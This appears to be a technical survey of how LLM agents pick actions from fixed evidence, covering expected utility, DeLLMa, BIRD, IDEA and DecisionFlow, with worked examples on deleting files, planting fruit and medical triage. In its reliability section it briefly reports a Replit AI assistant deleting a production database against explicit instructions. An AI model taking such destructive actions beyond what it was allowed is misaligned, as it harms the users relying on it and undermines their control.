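# How LLM agents can choose the best action from fixed information: decision-theoretic methods and their reliability

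## The decision problem when no more information can be had

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. An LLM agent is a system in which the model also chooses actions, such as calling software tools, editing files, making purchases or sending messages, usually over several steps. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, in which the language model predicts and the agentic system around it selects and carries out actions. The distinction is useful because a correct prediction does not settle what to do. For example, deleting a folder can be a mistake even when the model is right that the folder is probably redundant.

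Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, studies how to choose when the result of a choice is uncertain. Its standard method is to list what might be true, estimate how likely each possibility is and how good each outcome would be, and take the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Since 2024, several research groups have built systems that guide a language model through these steps instead of asking it directly what to do.

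Agents need a decision method because they seldom see everything relevant to their choice. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of agents in navigation and web tasks, models the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a common mathematical model of acting on incomplete evidence. At each step the agent receives an observation, adds it to the history of earlier ones and uses that history to choose an action, while the true state of the environment stays hidden. Normally the action produces a new observation and the loop continues. This section concerns the step at which the agent can get no more observations and must commit to an action.

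Most tests report the share of tasks that an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this average gives the same weight to a formatting slip and the deletion of someone's files. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

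Expected-utility methods define reliability more narrowly, as choosing well across the cases an agent meets, with each choice weighted by its consequences. One lost database can then outweigh hundreds of successful clean-ups, provided that someone has assigned the loss a realistic value. Rabanser and colleagues would probably find this inadequate, since they exclude severity from their overall score on the ground that averaging hides rare disasters.

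### States, beliefs, utilities and the best action

The agent's actions are the options open to it. A state is a fact about the world that the agent does not know and that affects how an action turns out. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system of this kind, defines a state in nearly the same way. A belief b gives each possible state s a probability b(s), and the probabilities add up to one. A utility U(s, a) is a number that measures how good action a is for the person the agent serves when the state is s.

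The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the possible states, with the probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ b(s) × U(s, a), summed over all states s

The Bayes action is the action with the highest expected utility under the belief. Its expected utility is the value of acting now:

V(b) = max EU(a), taken over all actions a

Suppose an agent has to clear old files from a company's disk. It can delete a folder or move it to an archive. From the logs, the folder appears to have a backup, but the agent cannot reach the backup server to check. Deleting the folder frees the most space and is worth +10 if there is a backup. If there is none, the company loses the files for good, and deleting is worth −500. Archiving frees a little less space and is worth +6 either way.

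| | A backup exists | No backup exists |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −500 |
| Archive | +6 | +6 |

Say the agent is 95% confident in the backup. Then deleting has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−500) = 9.5 − 25 = −15.5. Archiving has an expected utility of 6, so it is the Bayes action, and V(b) is 6.

Deleting is the better choice only if the agent is more than about 99.2% confident that a backup exists. If p is the probability of a backup, deleting wins when 10p − 500(1 − p) > 6, which simplifies to 510p > 506. Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. If there is a backup, archiving scores 4 points less than deleting. If there is none, deleting scores 506 points less than archiving. The second mistake is 126.5 times as large, so the odds in favour of a backup must be better than 126.5 to 1, whereas 95% confidence means odds of only 19 to 1.

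| Confidence in the backup | EU(delete) | EU(archive) | Bayes action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −41.0 | 6 | Archive |
| 95% | −15.5 | 6 | Archive |
| 99% | 4.9 | 6 | Archive |
| 99.5% | 7.45 | 6 | Delete |
| 99.9% | 9.49 | 6 | Delete |

The action most likely to turn out better may not have the highest expected value. At 95% confidence, deleting would turn out to be the better action 19 times out of 20, but its expected value is still lower. An agent that picks the most likely state and acts as if it were certain will delete at any confidence above 50%. Between 50% and 99.2%, that is always the wrong choice, even if the agent's probability estimate for the backup is reasonable.

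A fixed confidence threshold ("act if at least 95% sure") does not fix this, because the correct threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the files could be recreated with some effort, so that losing them has a utility of −50 instead of −500. Deleting at 95% confidence then has an expected utility of 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, which beats archiving, and the threshold for deleting falls to about 93.3%, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives a similar example, in which the chance of rain is 60%. Under one set of utilities, taking an umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. Under another set that ranks the outcomes identically, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. An agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well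 as which is better.

Archiving is what Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls a "safe" action. It never achieves the best result, but its utility does not depend on the unknown state, so an error in the agent's belief cannot reduce it. The expected utility of deleting, by contrast, changes by 5.1 points with each percentage point of confidence, and the right choice depends on whether the true figure is nearer 99% or 99.5%. The worse the bad outcome, the more precise the agent's probabilities have to be.

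### Why expected utility is the usual standard

One reason to take the Bayes action in every case is that this gives the highest average utility across all the cases an agent will meet, if its probabilities are the correct ones given its evidence. Each case has its own evidence and hidden state. Simeone shows that the average splits into separate terms, one for each possible body of evidence. What the agent does on seeing one body of evidence doesn't affect the terms for the others, so the agent can maximise each term separately. Choosing randomly between two actions doesn't help, because the result is an average of their expected utilities and cannot exceed the higher one. It also follows that the agent needs to carry forward only its belief, since two different sets of documents that lead to the same probabilities call for the same action.

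The traditional argument for caring about the average appeals to the long run. Suppose the agent is 95% confident about each of 1,000 separate folders and is right about 950 of them. Deleting them all gains 9,500 points and loses 25,000, for a total of −15,500, while archiving them all gains 6,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to such arguments: many choices are made only once, repeated trials may not be independent, and a very probable long-run result is still not certain. I think these objections apply differently to software than to people. The first is weaker for an agent that may clear folders every night than for a person who chooses a career once or twice. But copies of the same model are likely to misread the same ambiguous log in the same way, so the independence assumption looks weaker for them than for a gambler at a roulette wheel.

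The better-known answer starts from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries with known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes them. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that a component shared by two gambles makes no difference to which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, on a scale where only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

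Their construction also gives meaning to the numbers in the file example. Assigning archiving a utility of +6, on a scale from −500 to +10, means that the user would be indifferent between a safely archived folder and a gamble with a 99.2% chance of a clean deletion and a 0.8% chance of losing everything. The threshold expresses the same preference. If a user would refuse the gamble, their utilities are different and the agent should use a different threshold.

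Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to choices where the probabilities are not given. He derived both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from conditions on preferences among acts. These theorems derive numbers from coherent preferences, whereas an LLM agent derives a choice from numbers that a model has written down. The theorems do not guarantee that the model's numbers are reliable.

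They also rest on assumptions that an agent's designer can easily break. Savage's framework requires states that do not depend on the act. If the backup synchronises with the disk, deleting the folder also deletes the backup, so the agent should reason about the state "a backup exists that survives deletion" rather than "a backup exists". Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes, so a user violates it by saying that no saving of disk space could justify even the smallest risk to the files. Many people violate independence in a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money yields both preferences.

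Philosophers have built rival theories on such cases. The encyclopedia's entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as open challenges. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) adopts expected utility as the most widely shared benchmark without arguing that it is uniquely correct, which seems sensible.

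A risk-averse rule can be less careful than expected utility. Simeone describes an agent that values an action by the utility it secures with high probability, say 95%, and disregards the worst 5% of cases. With 95% confidence in the backup, the agent values deleting at +10, so it deletes. It would do so even if the loss were −5,000,000, because the rule doesn't count the size of a loss that falls within the disregarded 5%. If the agent disregarded only the worst 1%, it would archive. Expected utility always takes the size of the loss into account, but it depends heavily on the number that someone assigned to the disaster.

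### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the agent archives the folder, and a backup did exist. Deleting would have earned 10 points instead of 6, so the agent's regret, the utility it lost compared with the best action in hindsight, is 4. Archiving was still the right decision, because a good decision is the best choice given the evidence the agent had, even if another action would have led to a better outcome. Ronald Howard, who named the field of decision analysis, insisted in a Stanford Engineering profile that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome.

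A short test can rank a reckless agent above a careful one. If ten unrelated folders each have a 95% chance of having a backup, an agent that deletes them all has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of losing nothing. It then scores 100 points, against 60 for an agent that archives them all, so the reckless agent would rank first more often than not. Helzner argues that outcomes directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

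An agent that becomes 99.9% confident on thin evidence and then deletes a folder has chosen the Bayes action under its stated belief, but it has not made a good decision, because the evidence did not support that belief. One cannot tell from a single lost folder whether the cause was bad luck or a bad belief, and only a record of many cases can begin to separate the two.

Agents that learn from their own history can confuse the two. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 current models a recurring task with two tools. The log of past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In the scripted previous run, an agent sensibly picked the better tool, which then worked or failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool for the next run. One extra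 failure should hardly matter, since it lowers an 80% success rate over 180 runs to about 79.6%. Nakayashiki used only set-ups in which the better tool stayed clearly better after any single further result.

After a chance failure, models that read their own lesson picked the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Much of the effect came from logs that left out the fact that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably be taken as a sign of a fault. A smaller effect remained when the logs included that fact. The chance failure influenced the later choices of six of the eleven models, while the effect for the other five stayed below the study's ten-point margin. Adding three sentences to the writing instructions, which told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, reduced the rate of bad choices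 to 7.5%. The task was artificial, and Nakayashiki does not estimate how often real agents meet such situations. Even so, these models sometimes chose the worse tool because of one unlucky outcome, even though they had the correct evidence.

### When the information really is fixed

Fixed information is a restriction that circumstances impose, and nobody should prefer to decide under it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities in the standard way will always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision.

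An agent may have to decide on fixed information because it has no one to ask and nothing left to look up, as when a job runs overnight while the user is asleep and no tool can reach the backup server. It may also face a deadline, such as a disk that will be full before an answer could arrive. An irreversible final step is slightly different, because evidence may still arrive after the agent deletes the folder, sends the payment or posts the message, but too late to help. If the step is reversible, the agent can act, watch what happens and correct itself, so a poor first choice does less harm. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents that use tools should act or hold back, warns that acting before resolving uncertainty can cause errors that nobody can undo. Even when the evidence is fixed, an agent can reread its documents and recompute its probabilities for as long as time allows.

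In many other situations, the information seems fixed only because the designer gave the agent no way to ask for more. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. The traveller is usually there to supply these details. The paper describes earlier decision-theoretic work on agents as typically optimising a decision given a "static, pre-defined state of information", and cites DeLLMa (Liu and colleagues, 2024), the study of decision-oriented dialogue by Lin and colleagues (2024), and DecisionFlow (Chen and colleagues, 2025). That description fits DeLLMa and DecisionFlow, but it fits decision-oriented dialogue less well, because there an assistant and a person talk before they settle on a plan.

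Dong and colleagues meant to point out a gap, and their agent asks a question whenever the expected benefit exceeds the burden on the user. But the agent still has to solve the fixed-information problem. At every turn it computes V(b), the value of acting now, to judge whether another question is worthwhile, and when it stops asking, it takes the Bayes action under its current belief.

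## Turning a written situation into probabilities

An agent needs a belief before it can take the Bayes action, and usually all it has is text. DeLLMa, short for "Decision-making Large Language Model assistant", gets from the text to a choice in four steps:

1. The model lists unknown facts that affect the user's goal, with a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates how likely each value is, and a program turns the ratings into probabilities.
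3. The model ranks combinations of an action and a state, and the program turns the rankings into utilities.
4. From these numbers, the program works out the Bayes action.

In the main example from Liu and colleagues, a farmer in California has ten acres and wants to plant whichever fruit will earn the most next year. The model gets a summary of a September 2021 report by the US Department of Agriculture, along with the current price and yield of each fruit.

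### Listing what might be true

DeLLMa calls each unknown fact a factor, and a state assigns one value to every factor. With k factors that each have ℓ possible values, there are ℓ^k states. The 16 factors in the farming prompt are the climate, supply chain disruptions, and the price change and yield change for each of seven fruits. With three values per factor, there are 3^16 states, or about 43 million. If the farmer is choosing between only two fruits, there are six factors and 729 states.

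Later steps cannot restore a possibility that the list leaves out. In the file-clearing example, a model might list "a backup exists" and "no backup exists" but omit the possibility that the backup is corrupted. That possibility then gets no probability, however carefully the model rates the others. It is unclear how far the farming test examined this step. GPT-4's own list of market factors included weather and supply chains but not the price and yield of individual fruits, so the researchers seem to have added those themselves.

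### From words to numbers

The model rates each value as very likely, likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, unlikely or very unlikely. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper on *IDEA*, a later system of the same family, that models use such phrases more consistently than exact figures, because human writing is full of them and seldom gives precise probabilities.

The program then uses a table to convert each word to a score. The paper does not include the table, but the conference slides by Liu and colleagues show that "very likely" scores 6 and "very unlikely" scores 1. The program divides each score by the total for its factor, so the probabilities add up to one. In the example on the slides, scores of 1, 4 and 3 become 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

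If the scores between 6 and 1 are evenly spaced, GPT-4's published ratings for the climate work out as follows:

| Climate next season | GPT-4's rating | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued drought | Very likely | 6 | 50% |
| Mild improvement | Somewhat likely | 4 | 33% |
| Significant improvement | Unlikely | 2 | 17% |

So "very likely" means 50% here. With different ratings for the other two values, the same phrase could mean anything from 33% to 75%. For a factor with two values, the highest possible probability is 6/7, or about 86%. The agent in the file example needed more than 99.2% confidence before deleting a folder, so with this table it would never delete one, even with excellent evidence of a backup. Liu and colleagues present the procedure as a simple first version that other forecasting methods could replace. Decisions with one very bad outcome would need such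 a replacement.

### When factors move together

The program cannot go through 43 million states, so it samples them, using up to 64 states for each action in the main experiments. To build each state, it picks a value for each factor separately, according to that factor's probabilities, and combines the values. This treats the factors as independent, which Liu and colleagues assume for computational simplicity.

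In a made-up example, an avocado farm faces two uncertain factors, drought and price. The model rates continued drought "very likely" and an end to the drought "somewhat likely", which gives 60% and 40%. It likewise rates a high price "very likely" and a low price "somewhat likely". The farm yields 15 tons in a drought and 30 tons otherwise, and a ton sells for $4,000 or $2,000. If the two factors were independent, the probability of drought with a high price would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But drought makes avocados scarce and pushes the price up, so the two tend to occur together. The last column shows probabilities that reflect this link while keeping drought and a high price at 60% each.

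| State | Revenue | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, high price | $60,000 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Drought, low price | $30,000 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| No drought, high price | $120,000 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| No drought, low price | $60,000 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The expected revenue is $67,200 if the factors are independent and $61,500 if they are linked. If another fruit would reliably earn $65,000, assuming independence makes the farmer choose the wrong fruit, even though both separate forecasts are correct. The error comes mostly from the third row, where a large harvest at a high price gets a 24% chance instead of 5%. The average of price times yield equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far they move together. Assuming independence sets the covariance to zero, which distorts expected revenue because revenue is a product,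 but would do no harm if the utility were a sum of separate contributions from each factor.

The problem appears in one of the states in the published farming prompt, in which the climate improves significantly, yet the yields and prices of both apples and avocados fall.

The same independence assumption can be dangerous in the file example. Suppose a folder seems to have two backups and the agent is 95% confident that each one works. If the backups fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and deleting has an expected utility of about 8.7, which beats 6 for archiving. If both backups sit on one server that either works or doesn't, the chance is 5%, the same as with a single backup, and the agent should archive.

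Sampling can also miss unlikely states, though this is a smaller problem. A state with a 1% probability has about a 53% chance of not appearing in 64 samples. If the files are lost in that state, the agent will often decide without considering the loss.

### Testing the forecasts

Forecasts are calibrated if things called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A score of 0.062 means stated probabilities were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The researchers worked out the true values by hand from Department of Agriculture reports and web searches.

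They also computed the error after replacing the true values with random ones, and reported the log loss, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what happened. Lower values are better for both the error and the log loss.

| Model | Calibration error | Calibration error with random "true" values (± standard deviation) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.062 | 0.135 ± 0.092 | 1.11 |
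| Claude 3 | 0.142 | 0.157 ± 0.084 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.113 ± 0.083 | 1.09 |

Liu and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that the forecasts are well calibrated and much better than the random baseline. All three errors are within one standard deviation of the random result, so random answers could fairly easily have produced them. The prompt covers only 16 factors in a single season, which is very little data for measuring calibration.

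Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who knows nothing about fruit can be calibrated by always giving each of three values a probability of one third, since each guess is right a third of the time. Log loss is the better test here. Those equal probabilities give a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the researchers averaged the loss over factors with three values, as their prompt suggests, Gemini 1.5 barely beat that baseline, GPT-4 was slightly worse and Claude 3 was clearly worse.

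### Removing the forecasts

Liu and colleagues then changed the forecasts and measured how often DeLLMa picked the fruit that went on to earn the most across 120 planting problems. One version gave every value of a factor the same probability, another removed one factor at random, and a third added redundant or unrepresentative factors.

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
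| Full method | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, discarding the forecasts changed the result by two problems out of 120. GPT-4 with equal probabilities still did better than GPT-4 with ordinary prompts. Most of its gain must therefore have come from another part of the method, probably from having to compare the fruits under specific imagined seasons. Removing a single factor lowered GPT-4's score more than removing all the probabilities did. This fits that explanation, though a difference of four problems is small.

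The result doesn't show that probabilities are unimportant in general. DeLLMa's conversion table already produces fairly flat forecasts, so making them completely flat is a mild change, and Claude 3 did solve ten fewer problems without its forecasts. The equal-probability runs also may not have removed the forecasts entirely. The published prompt for the ranking step includes the model's own ratings, and one of GPT-4's explanations gives "very likely" continued drought as one reason for its top choice. If the equal-probability runs kept those ratings in the prompt, the forecasts could still have influenced the rankings. Including the ratings would also be a flaw in the full method, because it would count likely states twice, since the program samples them more often and the model ranks them higher.

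### Fitting the numbers instead

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), another early system, also has the model name factors and rate likelihoods in words, but it does not use the ratings directly. For a question such as whether to build a charging station at a given site, the model first writes sentences describing situations that favour each answer, then condenses them into factors. Next, it rates how likely the answer is for up to 128 complete combinations of factor values. A fixed table converts seven phrases to percentages, from 0% for "very unlikely" to 100% for "very likely". Finally, a program fits one probability to each factor value so that the combined probabilities match the ratings as closely as possible.

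The rule for combining them multiplies odds. If two factor values each make an answer 75% likely, or 3 to 1, together they make it 9 to 1, or 90%. This avoids DeLLMa's ceiling, but it relies just as heavily on the factors being independent. Five such values give odds of 243 to 1, enough to justify deleting the folder in the file example. But if all five restate the same line in a log, the odds should still be 3 to 1.

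Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions. Both conditions in a pair supported the same answer, and people had judged which supported it more strongly or whether they were equal. The system had to give each condition a probability without seeing the other. BIRD scored 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and then stated a probability, which is below the 0.33 expected from guessing. It scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions together and only had to choose, so its difficulty was largely in putting separate judgments on a common numerical scale. The fitting added little, since rough starting values of 75%, 50% and 25% already gave 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 model. As in DeLLMa, breaking the question into factors seems to have helped more than refining the numbers.

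He et al. found that BIRD was less accurate than simply asking a model for a probability. They compared the two methods on five sets of two-way decisions, including loan applications and stock movements, and BIRD did worse with all three sizes of the Qwen-3 model they tested. Their own system, IDEA, learns the word-to-number table from the model's answers. It also asks the model to fill in all the unknown factors together, so that related factors, such as high income and stable employment, tend to occur together. With the largest Qwen-3 model, IDEA made 78.6% of decisions correctly, compared with 73.2% for simply asking and 71.4% for BIRD. Going back to a fixed table lowered IDEA's accuracy to 71.8%, as did filling in the unknown factors at random. The details of the probabilities therefore mattered much more in these tests than they did for GPT-4 in the farming test. With the smallest model,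 however, IDEA beat simply asking by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Forecasting in 2026

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, and AI forecasting has improved much since. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

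Other results are similar. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That claim is more disputed. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the price they were given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, but it acknowledges that the sample is small, and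 the company has an interest in the answer.

A current model would probably forecast the farmer's season better than GPT-4 did, but an agent's own task differs from a public forecasting question in important ways. Typical questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. These questions came with a defined set of possible answers, whereas an agent must first work out which states to consider. Bots can also search for news, and Metaculus (2026) helps pay for their searches. An agent with fixed information can't search, and there is no market price for whether one company's folder has a backup. Forecasting world events is also a different skill from judging one's own chances of completing a task.

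The most direct check is to record an agent's probabilities on the kind of task it performs and compare them with what happened. This works poorly for the very high probabilities that irreversible actions require. Among 1,000 folders, about 8 would lack a backup if the true probability of having one were 99.2%, and about 5 would if it were 99.5%. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, yet the agent should delete at 99.5% and gains nothing by deleting at 99.2%.

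## Turning goals into utilities and choosing an action

An agent needs utilities as well as probabilities, and it usually has to infer the utilities from a sentence or two about what the user wants.

Some goals should be easy to turn into utilities. The farmer in DeLLMa's main example wants the most profit, and Liu and colleagues define the true utility of a fruit as its price times its yield in the following year. A program could multiply the two if the forecasts were numbers, but DeLLMa describes its states in words, such as an "increase" in the avocado price, so the language model has to judge which outcomes are better.

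### Ranking imagined outcomes

DeLLMa has the model rank outcomes instead of scoring them one by one. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods on a variety of tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. People's comparisons were less noisy than their scores and typically faster to collect, although each comparison carried less information. GPT-4 similarly did much better in the BIRD tests when it could see both conditions together.

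The third step of DeLLMa works as follows:

1. The program samples 64 states from the forecasts and pairs each state with every action. With four fruits, this makes 256 combinations, such as planting apples in a season with continued drought and a higher apple price.
2. It shuffles the combinations and divides them into batches of 32. Each batch shares a quarter of its combinations with the one before, or half in a second test about picking stocks.
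3. The model ranks each batch from best to worst for the user's goal and explains its top choice.
4. The program turns the rankings into pairwise preferences and fits a utility to each combination.

For a choice among four fruits, this takes about ten calls to the model. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) notes that the order of the options can affect a language model's judgement. Shuffling doesn't remove this effect, but it stops it from consistently favouring one action.

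A batch may compare apples in a drought with avocados in a wet year, even though the farmer cannot choose the weather. The method needs such comparisons because comparing fruits only under the same weather would show which is better in each case, but not whether avocados gain more in wet years than they lose in droughts.

One published ranking suggests that GPT-4 sometimes ranked outcomes by something other than the goal. According to the figures in its prompt, an acre of apples earned about $4,600 and an acre of grapefruit about $11,100. GPT-4's first choice was to plant apples in a season when the apple price rises, the apple yield stays the same, and grapefruit rises in both price and yield. The apple price would have to more than double to match what grapefruit already earned. GPT-4 explained that it preferred rising prices and stable yields, so it seems to have considered the direction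 of each change and ignored the amounts. Apples turned out to be the better crop that year, so DeLLMa solved this problem despite a poor judgement of utility.

### Fitting numbers to the rankings

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of turning a ranking into pairs. In the first, every combination beats all those ranked below it, so a batch of 32 yields 496 preferences. In the second, the only preferences are for the top combination over each of the other 31. This discards the order of the rest, but it may be safer when the lower ranks are guesswork, as Liu and colleagues suspect they were for stock prices.

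The program then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to measure the strength of players. It gives each item i a utility u(i) and assumes that the chance of preferring i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed preferences most likely. The gap between two items' utilities measures how reliably one is preferred to the other. If the utilities are equal, each item is preferred half the time. An item whose utility is one unit higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose utility is 4.6 units higher is preferred about 99% of the time.

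Only the gaps between utilities affect these probabilities, so adding the same number to every utility doesn't change them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a global ranking is possible only if the comparisons link all the items together. DeLLMa's batches therefore have to share some combinations. Otherwise, there would be no way to tell whether the best outcome in one batch was better than the worst in another.

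The model also has trouble with perfectly consistent rankings. If A always beats B, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their utilities grows, so the best gap is infinite. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) adds a penalty for large utilities. This keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

A model's preferences can also be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences. A single ranking cannot contain such a cycle, but rankings of overlapping batches can contradict one another, and the fitted utilities are then a compromise between them.

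### Averaging and taking the maximum

In the fourth step, the program averages each action's utilities over the n sampled states and picks the action with the highest average:

EU(a) ≈ (1/n) × Σ U(s, a), summed over the sampled states

The program can use an unweighted average because it sampled likely states more often. It calculates this average without the language model.

The program evaluates every action on the same sampled states, which makes the comparison fairer. Suppose good and bad seasons are equally likely, a good season adds $20,000 to the revenue of either fruit, and avocados always earn $2,000 more than apples. If the program drew 64 separate seasons for each fruit, apples would get enough extra good seasons to look better in about one run in eight. With the same 64 seasons for both fruits, avocados come out exactly $2,000 ahead every time.

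### Do the rankings match people's preferences?

Liu and colleagues showed people pairs of combinations, asked which they preferred for the stated goal, and compared the answers with DeLLMa's. DeLLMa's preferences matched people's on 70.4% of pairs with GPT-4, 69.6% with Gemini 1.5 and 65.3% with Claude 3. Two people agreed 77.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe the human and model rates as "on par", but this overstates Claude 3's result because random choices would match people's on about half the pairs.

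The annotators were the paper's authors, so agreement with them shows whether the model interpreted the farming task as its designers did, but is weak evidence of what farmers want. The annotators could also answer that they were uncertain, which probably lowered their agreement with each other. An agreement rate also counts every pair equally. A model that disagrees with people on 30% of pairs may be harmless if those pairs are all close calls, but dangerous if they include disastrous outcomes.

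### A table of attributes instead of imagined states

DecisionFlow takes a different approach. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, have the model build a table with a row for each action and a column for each attribute that matters, then score the rows. There are four steps:

1. The model extracts the actions, attributes and constraints from the text and fills in the table.
2. It gives each entry a weight for its importance to the goal, and entries with weights at or below a cutoff drop out.
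3. It turns the remaining entries into numbers and writes a formula that adds them up, along with the constraints.
4. It picks the permitted action with the highest total and writes an explanation. This covers the attributes that counted most, the constraints that ruled out other actions, and the reasons why the runner-up lost.

If r(i, j) is the number for action i on attribute j and w(i, j) is its weight, the total is

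Score(i) = Σ w(i, j) × r(i, j), summed over the attributes that pass the cutoff

The cutoff is meant to remove distracting factors. If the goal is to treat patients fairly, their social status should not count. Chen and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.3 on medical triage problems and kept the top three factors for each fruit or stock. The triage results were sensitive to the cutoff. GPT-4o averaged 79% at 0.3, but only about 60% at 0.1 or 0.5. Someone facing a new kind of decision would not know in advance which cutoff to use.

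In one triage problem, a paramedic can save only one of two people after a bombing. A young woman has severe injuries and may die even with treatment. The suspected bomber has stopped breathing but would probably survive if treated. The paramedic's instructions are to do the most good overall. The model scored the two patients as follows:

| | Medical condition (weight × score) | Chance of survival (weight × score) | Total |
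|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.85 × 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Suspected bomber | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 1.62 |

The total here is a weighted score, although Chen and colleagues call it an expected utility. An expected utility would multiply the value of saving the patient by the chance of survival, whereas DecisionFlow adds that chance as one more merit. Both methods favour the bomber in this case, but they can disagree about other pairs of patients who will die without treatment. With all the weights at 0.9, a patient with a condition score of 1 and a 5% chance of survival gets a total of 0.945, while one with a condition score of 0.6 and a 40% chance of survival gets 0.90. The weighted score favours the first patient, although treatment is eight times as likely to save the second.

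A weighted sum can be a true expected utility only if each attribute contributes to utility separately, each uncertain entry is an average over the possible states, and each attribute has the same weight for every action. The farming and stock problems come closer to meeting these conditions because the model can enter forecasts in the table. The triage example also breaks the last condition, since survival has a weight of 0.85 for one patient and 0.9 for the other.

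Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to check each step in 80 cases, of which 40 were medical, 20 agricultural and 20 financial. Scoring and filtering was the weakest step:

| Step | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | 95% |
| Scoring and filtering | 80% |
| Defining the formula | 93% |
| Deciding and explaining | 94% |
| Overall | 70% |

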